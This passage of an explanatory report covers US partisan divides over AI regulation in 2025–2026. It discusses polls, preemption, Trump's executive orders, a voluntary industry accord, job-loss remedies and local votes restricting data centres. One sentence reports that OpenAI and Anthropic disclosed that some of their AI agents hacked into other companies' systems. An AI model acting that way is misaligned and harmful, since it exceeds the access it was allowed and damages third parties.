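| Star-Telegram, June 2026 | Government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Government should do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |
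| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The two widest gaps come from questions about whether the government is doing enough. In 2026 these questions are partly about Trump, and a Republican who would welcome a testing law may hesitate to say that Trump's administration has fallen short. The polls also differ in their samples and methods, so this explanation is only a guess. If it's right, these questions overstate how far voters divide over the content of a safety bill.

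The gap between the parties in Annenberg's polling was also not growing. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had said the government was doing too little, a difference of 24 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) correctly reported that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans "alike" held this view, but that description did not convey the size of the gap.

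#### Preemption

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, has publicly opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. It surveyed almost 6,200 people for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Nationally, 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

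When Annenberg asked in February and March who should take the lead, though, 52% said the federal government and only 15% said the states, with the same 15% in each party. A third weren't sure. A voter can want Congress to lead without wanting it to stop her state from acting, which is roughly the position of a legislator who favours a federal floor.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which each person considered a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data-centre power. The person then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters on both sides were more likely to vote for candidates who supported liability. Republican-aligned voters were fairly neutral nationally on limiting state laws, but in the 17 states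 where Trump did best they were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported it, and in blue states they were more likely to.

This result is weaker than the "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" that Toscano and Stone say the institute found in three polls during 2025, but it is probably more useful, because red states elect many of the Republicans in Congress. Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating people's reports about changing their vote with caution. People who have just read a single fact about an invented candidate have little else on which to base their answer.

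### Opinion of AI companies

Republicans and Democrats had similar levels of confidence in AI companies in 2024, but by February 2026 Democrats had less. Gottfried and colleagues report that over this period, the share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of highly visible companies, shows a similar split over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. These gaps are measured in points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with party gaps in percentage points.

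Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a gap of one point. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the dispute doesn't seem to have divided opinion of the company by party. Perhaps Republicans didn't mind the refusal. Or perhaps many people had no firm view of the company, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of adults used Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

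Republicans have a better opinion of AI companies than Democrats do, but few voters in either party trust the companies to give safety enough priority. *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (Common Dreams, 2025) reports that just 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats did in a late 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that opposes preemption, commissioned the poll and had a stake in the answer, but the shares are so low that most Republicans would probably remain unconvinced even if the question were fairer.

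### Do Democrats simply use AI more?

Democrats and Republicans might have different opinions about AI because they have different experience with it. Bloom and Makridis (2026) examined this in *The Politics of AI*, using data from Gallup's panel of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work.

That difference arises mostly because Democrats are more likely to have the education and office jobs that go with using AI. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education, the gap became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, the gap reversed. A Democratic and a Republican accountant with similar degrees should therefore use AI about equally often.

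Democrats and Republicans have started to differ in their beliefs about AI, even where they use it at similar rates. Through 2025, workers in the two parties did not differ measurably in how likely they thought AI was to displace them, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. Annenberg's summer survey also found almost identical use not tied to any particular job, with 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans using AI many times a month or nearly every day. Heavy users are more optimistic about AI than people who never use it, but because the parties use it about equally, differences in use can't explain much of the gap between them.

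### Is AI regulation a consensus issue?

These polls show that most voters in both parties like the idea of rules for AI. It is much less certain that they would defend a particular bill against their own party's leaders, though supporters of regulation often cite the polls as proof of a national consensus.

Some of the most-quoted numbers come from groups that want regulation, including the AI Policy Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and Demand Progress. Sponsorship can't explain the majorities, however, because Annenberg also finds them, and so does Fox News, which has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm conduct its polls together. Sponsors have more influence over which questions pollsters ask, and an advocacy group has little reason to pay for a question whose answer might embarrass it.

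A subtler problem with the Maryland surveys is that their 2026 questions covered policies that earlier surveys had already found popular in both parties. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) lists 106 policies with majorities on both sides, across 14 topics that include immigration and abortion. Because the same method finds agreement even on abortion, the agreement it finds on AI is fairly weak evidence of what Congress will do.

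People also agree easily when a proposal seems to have no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's question, as reported, mentioned no drawback to reviewing models. But support doesn't collapse when pollsters mention a drawback. The Maryland participants read that rules could slow innovation, and Fox News made voters choose between innovation and the public interest. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that eight in ten preferred careful development even when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China. These drawbacks are still rather abstract, and a voter might answer differently if a medical tool she wanted would be delayed by a year.

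Voters who agree on a general aim can still divide by party over the details. The Maryland survey found large majorities in both parties for international treaties on AI. But when Fox News asked in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

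#### How American opinion compares

In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to private ones. The American majorities are therefore not just a product of American politics or of one pollster's wording.

#### How much the issue matters to voters

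A popular rule may still change few votes. Toscano and Stone gave parents a list of worries about their children's future, and 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects, behind health (51%), crime (50%) and education (47%). That is high for a new subject, but AI's effect on jobs is a very different issue from audits of frontier models. Fox News found in May that 77% of respondents considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent, though it is easy to call an issue urgent when a pollster asks about it on its own.

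Opinions on AI are not especially fixed either. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Their two answers about AI's expected effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people evidently have real views, but a fair number gave a noticeably different answer four months later.

#### Would support survive a party cue?

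These polls mostly describe a rule without naming the party that wants it. Toscano and Stone went further and removed the speakers' names from quotations about AI. 44% of respondents agreed with a statement by Republican Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". The method is sensible for measuring which arguments appeal to people, but voters in a real campaign would know that Hawley was speaking and that Trump disagreed.

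In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would, in his words, "self-police". Two weeks later, 61% of Republican likely voters in the Georgia poll still wanted the government to do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Many of them may not have heard of the accord, and without an earlier poll there is no way to tell whether it had already reduced Republican support for regulation.

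## When did officials start to divide, and did "AI safety" take a party label?

Local and state officials were already divided by party over regulating AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The divide seems to have narrowed in 2023, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress were still writing joint recommendations at the end of 2024. By mid-2026, the party of a member of Congress was a fairly good guide to whether he or she sounded positive or critical about AI. The Trump administration turned against the word "safety" in 2025 but kept the government's existing voluntary tests of AI models. In June 2026, Trump told agencies to design a further voluntary testing scheme, this time in the name of security.

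### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the party gap from 32 points to 16.

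The 2022 gap is close to the 29 points that Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators a few months earlier, which suggests that it was real. The narrowing is less certain. Hatz and colleagues questioned different officials each year, so they couldn't see whether individuals changed their minds. Support for regulation clearly rose overall, but once they adjusted for age, education and other traits, the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant.

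The parties differed much more over policies than over risks. They differed significantly on only two of 17 questions about AI's likely effects, from surveillance to jobs. On those two, Republicans were more pessimistic about physical health and quality of life. The parties differed significantly on 13 of 15 specific policies, all except stricter data privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition.

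Some of those 13 policies revive old party disputes. The parties differed most, by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, over a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The policy closest to safety legislation was regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". The parties were only about 0.6 points apart on it, and 72% of all the officials approved. But the survey ended before President Joe Biden issued his main order on AI and before Donald Trump promised to repeal it, so it shows what officials thought when they had few party cues to follow.

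### The House task force

In early 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 House members from each party to a task force on AI. Its 273-page report contained 66 findings and 85 recommendations (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, told reporters that Americans deserved protection from malicious uses of AI (NOTUS, *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*). Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, later recalled that all 24 members had signed the recommendations and called the work "a really fun experience".

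The members agreed partly by leaving hard questions open. They listed several ways for Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws and recommended a study. They did not conclude that restrictions on "open" models, which anyone can download and run, were appropriate, but they left room for them later. They wanted more research on evaluating AI, yet the section-by-section account by Kudrin and colleagues includes no proposal to require tests or audits of frontier developers. Some of this agreement was probably what Jacobson and colleagues call "pseudo-consensus", since a Democrat could see the report as a first step and a Republican could see it as a reason to wait.

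Even so, 24 members of a divided House spent most of a year on the subject and agreed on a text. It's hard to imagine the same group doing so in 2026, when Obernolte and his Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu of California, disagreed over Obernolte's draft bill.

### Congress by mid-2026

In June 2026 the Washington news outlet NOTUS published the broadest attempt to sort members of Congress by their views on AI. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, collected public statements and bills from as many members as she could and classified each member as positive about AI, critical or mixed. She found enough material on 256 of them, slightly under half of Congress. (Her party totals, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

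Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. That leaves at least a quarter of the Democrats and about one in six Republicans who were mixed.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to ask whether her label was right, interviewed ten, received statements from 38 more, and changed some classifications as a result. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. Their press staff sent anxious messages saying that "critical" was too simple and that the member also supported innovation. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that without action on AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email he sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing, and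 she moved him to mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change; it considered its member very positive rather than mixed.

If those dozen Democrats had stayed in the critical category, it would have held about 68% of the party's classified members, almost exactly mirroring the Republicans. The database is therefore weak evidence that Democrats are less united than Republicans. It is better evidence that many Democrats don't want to be known as against AI, even though their public statements sound that way.

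The categories also combine different issues. A member could count as critical for sponsoring a bill to protect states' power to regulate AI, or as positive for wanting faster permits for power lines and data centres. Neither position shows how the member would vote on audits of frontier models. No Republican who spoke to Mathur wanted to rule out all regulation, and Troy Downing of Montana asked only for "a more permissive environment". The database shows that members of Congress have largely divided by party in their general attitude to AI. This division makes a party fight over safety bills more likely, but it doesn't show that one has already happened.

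Evidence from a single point in time also can't show when the change happened. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, told Mathur that much of the bipartisanship "ground to a halt" during his three years there. He blamed the hands-off approach Trump took at the start of his second presidential term.

### From "safety" to "security"

Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government, and also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. A Republican who disliked the provisions on discrimination had some reason to see "AI safety" as part of the same agenda. In its 2024 platform, released while the House task force was still at work, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order and replace it with policy "rooted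 in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's administration had created the institute to test advanced models, and the testing continued after the name changed. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic submitting models to the centre under both names.

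In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. Its main example of a harmful influence was the diversity, equity and inclusion policies that Republicans were already fighting in universities and companies. The order encouraged people to see developers' safeguards as a way of imposing political opinions, though it had little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

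#### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the company most closely associated with the word "safety". In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused it of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt smaller rivals. The conflict became much more serious in February 2026, when the company refused to lift its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

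The two sides were arguing about who decides how the military uses a product it has bought, not about whether the law should require testing. But Trump's language gave Anthropic's caution a party label. The label doesn't seem to have lasted, since Republicans and Democrats gave the company almost the same reputation score that May, and by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was signing a document alongside Trump.

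#### The order of 2 June 2026

By spring 2026, the hacking potential of Anthropic's new model Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington. The White House drafted an order under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said that the United States led China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026).

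Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. The government's review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. Under the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval, and it refers repeatedly to "security" but never to "safety".

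*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a major reversal. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* more cautiously calls it the administration's first action on the national security risks of advanced models, taken while still supporting innovation. The cautious reading is better because companies were already submitting models voluntarily and the order covers only cyber risks. Its importance was political, because a Republican could now express concern about a dangerous model and still agree with the president.

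#### The September accord and "Super Intelligence"

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers:

- internal controls on what a model can do, including controls to prevent hacking and misuse for biological or chemical weapons
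- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' findings.

The accord includes standard components of safety legislation, but nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also brought back the language of safety. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a commitment to "a safe future for everyone" and an acknowledgement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms less generously as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

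On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. In November he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The renaming may cause more confusion than the earlier quarrel over "safety". When progressives propose a ban on superintelligence, they mean future systems that would exceed human abilities. A voter who learned the word from Trump could reasonably think progressives want to ban all AI.

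### What moved the parties?

Of these steps, the repeal of Biden's order and the platform promise that preceded it probably did the most to move Republicans. Nobody surveyed members of Congress before and after each step, so this judgement relies on timing and on what members say. Magaziner is a Democrat, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also told NOTUS that the president was the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. Magaziner's complaint and Fong's remark both fit Frances Lee's finding that presidents divide senators even on subjects with little ideological content. But Republican officials were already less keen on regulation in 2022, so Trump seems to have turned an existing inclination into the party's position.

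The institute's new name and the order on "woke AI" look more like reflections of that position. In his speech, Vance told foreign governments what the repeal had already made clear at home. Democrats, meanwhile, may have reacted to the industry's association with Trump. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Mathur that technology executives had appeared at Trump's inauguration, which made them easy enemies for a party that opposes him.

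By the time of the June order, Trump was publicly backing tests of AI models, and some Republicans moved with him. The House Republican Policy Committee circulated an explanation of the order and warned that AI models could find unknown software flaws and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. But when AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Johnson argued that they could slow down without Congress. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, notes that Sacks made the same argument. Johnson did want Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet and agree on a common approach.

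The parties' leaders therefore disagree less about whether models need testing than about whether the law should require it. But they aren't firmly divided on a legal requirement, since John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

### Republicans against the White House

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most persistent Republican critic of the AI industry in Congress. He has investigated AI's "existential risk", proposed making developers liable for harm, and joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed a state AI "bill of rights" in late 2025 and defended states' power to regulate AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former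 chief strategist, went further in October 2025, signing a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public supports it.

These men want different things. Bannon's position is close to that of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, while DeSantis objects mainly to the federal government overruling Florida. Several House Republicans whom NOTUS interviewed after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also differed in what they wanted. Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal ban on such laws because of privacy and safety concerns. Clay Higgins of Louisiana thought states were a good place to try things out, and Blake Moore of Utah worried about what technology companies were doing to children. They probably would not all support frontier audits.

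Some Republicans also feared for their seats. In a December 2025 memo, the strategist Chapin Fay warned the party's congressional leaders against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". In September 2026 Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan and later lost, said that a warning by Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development".

### Democrats between a pause and a bargain

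Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and make violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The day after the November election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda on its first day in power, and Casar endorsed her post.

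Lori Trahan of Massachusetts tried a different approach in June, when she and Obernolte released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. She said it would address the dangers "without smothering American innovation". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the reaction. The AFL-CIO union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the preemption. A commission of House Democrats, led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Republican leaders were hardly more welcoming. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte.

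Lieu's commission consults industry as well as unions and campaigners, and it does not seek to abolish AI. Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but objected that she had no real agreement behind her. He promised Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. Some of the party's caution has to do with campaign money, which Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS was a likely influence on members. Some Democrats also share the Republican worry about falling behind China.

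Interest in public ownership crosses these divisions. In June, Sanders proposed a fund through which the government would own half of each major AI company and could use its votes to block harmful decisions. The same week, Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". He was talking about sharing the profits rather than controlling the models.

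The November elections added more Democratic proposals, but the party hasn't settled on one. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the proposals range from federal technical standards to a charter like the one a national bank needs. Abdul El-Sayed, who beat Rogers in Michigan, wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Manny Rutinel, a new House member from Colorado, would require incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent reviews before major releases. The reviews are the easiest of these to defend to Republicans, because the companies that signed Trump's accord have already promised to hire outside evaluators.

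## Have job losses and data centres become party issues?

Neither had become a clear party issue among voters by December 2026. People in both parties worry that AI will replace workers, and local votes to restrict data centres passed in Kansas as well as in California. Politicians are more divided, but mostly over remedies, such as whether to tax companies that automate, or whether a bill that makes data centres pay for power lines should also loosen environmental law.

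### Who expects AI to cost jobs

The closest study of job fears and party is *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026). In November 2023, YouGov asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them. The researchers then grouped people by the pattern of their answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis. As Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the groups come from people's beliefs rather than from traits such as age or income. Any match between the groups and party is therefore a finding rather than a result of how the groups were defined.

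They found four groups:

- **Substituters** expect AI to replace workers, push down wages and widen inequality.
- **Complementers** expect it to make workers more skilled and the economy larger.
- **Skeptics** doubt the predicted effects or have no firm view of them.
- **Uncertains** don't know what to expect.

Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers, and the two groups wanted different things from government. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) reports that Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, all of which might slow the loss of jobs. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* reports that they favoured retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse job.

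*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reported that Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic, which may surprise anyone who started following the subject in 2026. The paper describes the party divide as "not yet entrenched", but its abstract makes the stronger claim that these beliefs were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines".

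The cautious version is safer, mainly because of the date. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in general in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The Republican lean among Substituters may since have shrunk or reversed. Magistro has a grant to study this through four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months, and one of her questions is whether beliefs change differently in each party.

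Bloom and Makridis found no party gap until early 2026 in workers' fears of losing their own jobs to AI, which also counts against a strong partisan divide. This is consistent with the earlier survey, since people can expect AI to destroy many jobs without expecting to lose their own.

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, the same research team, report a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Participants judged invented scenarios whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred AI to globalisation, but less so when AI came with job losses. In the United States, Democrats were generally optimistic even then, while Republicans became more sceptical.

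Politicians may see AI's effect on jobs differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often expected AI to complement workers, and they favoured long-term measures. Citizens were more likely to expect AI to replace workers, and they wanted protection from short-term harm. If members of Congress resemble Canadian councillors, they may favour long-term measures such as training programmes when voters want immediate help.

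Either party could still take up AI and jobs as its own issue. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that both could lean for or against AI, by appealing either to its economic promise or to the damage it does to workers. The working paper *AI labor politics* finds that AI adoption is correlated with higher Democratic vote shares in many counties, unlike the adoption of industrial robots. Democrats may therefore hear more complaints from exposed workers. The correlation doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote, though, since those counties may simply have more graduates and office jobs.

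### Rival remedies for job losses

Republicans and Democrats have cooperated most on finding out how AI is affecting jobs. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Warner also has a bill with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, to create a commission that would recommend ways for Congress to support workers.

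| Remedy | Proposal | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Count the layoffs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (Republican) and Warner (Democrat) |
| Study what workers need | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Warner (Democrat) and Rounds (Republican) |
| Pay for retraining | National Workforce Transition Fund | Warner (Democrat) |
| Tax automation | A "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers | Bernie Sanders (independent, sits with Democrats) |
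| Limit automated firing | No Robot Bosses Act | Bob Casey and Brian Schatz (Democrats) |

Warner's fund would also pay for tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. According to Crowell & Moring, the money would come from revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data-centre equipment. The No Robot Bosses Act, which dates from 2023, would stop employers from relying on software alone to hire, discipline or dismiss people.

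The two joint bills would gather information, while the other three proposals would spend, tax or restrict, and none of those three has a Republican lead sponsor. Five proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but Jacobson and colleagues saw something similar in the states, where legislators who agreed that AI needed attention divided over which policy tools to use. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican local officials were significantly less supportive than Democratic officials of taxing companies' use of robots, and even of retraining.

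In late 2023, the voters keenest on taxing automation leaned Republican, but Republican officials showed little enthusiasm for it. A populist such as Hawley could try to bring the two closer together. Immigration limits would be easier for the party because they are the only remedy favoured by the Substituters that Republican leaders already want. Magistro and colleagues point to Quebec, where the Parti Québécois proposed filling labour shortages with robots instead of immigrant workers. If Republican leaders borrowed the idea, the argument about AI would become another argument about immigration, and voters would easily know which side they were on.

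Democrats don't agree among themselves either. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill from his own party that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. He thought its restrictions were too broad.

### How a data centre can raise a household's bill

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city. Its neighbours' bills can rise even if it pays for all the power it uses.

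The cost starts with capacity, meaning the power plants that a grid operator needs to have available on the hottest and coldest days. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, buys capacity through auctions. Plant owners offer a price for being available for a year, and PJM pays every plant it accepts in an area the highest price it has to accept there. When PJM expects more demand, it has to accept higher offers, so electricity suppliers pay more for all the capacity they need, including the part that serves ordinary homes.

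In PJM's July 2024 capacity auction, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day. The total cost for the year from June 2025 was $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's market, recalculated the auction without data-centre demand and got a total about $9.3 billion lower. That difference is roughly $140 for each of the region's 67 million residents, although businesses pay a good part of it. The calculation is hypothetical, and plant closures and delays in connecting new plants also made capacity scarce, but data centres appear to have contributed substantially to the increase.

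The next cost is transmission. A utility may have to build a substation or a high-voltage line to serve the new customer, and the rules often spread the cost of shared lines across everyone in the area. If the developer then cancels the project or uses less power than it forecast, other customers may have to cover the shortfall.

State regulators decide who pays for much of this. They can put data centres in a separate customer class and charge them a minimum. Ohio's regulator did so in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, a large utility. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. This protects households from paying for unused lines. It does much less to protect them from higher prices in the capacity auction, where extra demand raises the price for everyone.

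Data centres can lower other customers' electricity rates where the grid has spare power and lines, because they share the fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster-growing demand tended to have smaller price rises. Data centres also can't account for the whole national increase, which WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) puts at 39% over five years. But voters whose bills have gone up can easily blame a data centre they see under construction.

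### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 restrictive measures, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. In all three sources, the one exception is Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

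Many of the measures were much milder than a total ban. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. Some imposed a pause of about 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that banned for ten years any facility using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Ohio had the most measures, and supporters of limits won all of them. In Piqua, a small city in a county that Trump carried easily in 2024, voters passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports. In Upper Sandusky, also in a strongly Republican area, nearly 77% voted for a ban. Majorities that large in such places must include many Republicans.

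These margins probably overstate national opposition, because towns vote on data centres mostly where opponents have organised. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). An Ohio Northern University poll in October found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, well below the share that voted for restrictions in many of the state's towns. National polls still find majorities against local construction. In a Pew survey, six in ten said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre nearby, and in a Heatmap survey in August, 75% were opposed. Capital B reports that most Republicans are opposed too.

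WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) attributes the result there mainly to electricity bills, along with noise, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. Businesses opposed to the restrictions argue that towns are turning away money. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation counts $40 billion of past and planned investment in the state's data centres through 2030, along with jobs and local taxes. Most projects that already have permits will go ahead, so the restrictions will mainly affect future ones.

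Neither party's leaders have sent a consistent cue, and either party can include both governors who want investment and residents who don't want a substation nearby. Trump has said that communities which reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", but Piqua's voters evidently disregarded that warning. Republican-run Texas paused approvals in August 2026, and its Democratic governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium. Maine's Democratic-controlled legislature approved what the columnist vanden Heuvel calls the first statewide ban, but Janet Mills, the Democratic governor, vetoed it.

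### The Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress was less united than the towns. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure, including data centres. It also orders the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to rewrite its pricing rules so that large data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. RTTNews' *Congress Passes Key Energy And Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) puts the cost to data centres at $35 billion.

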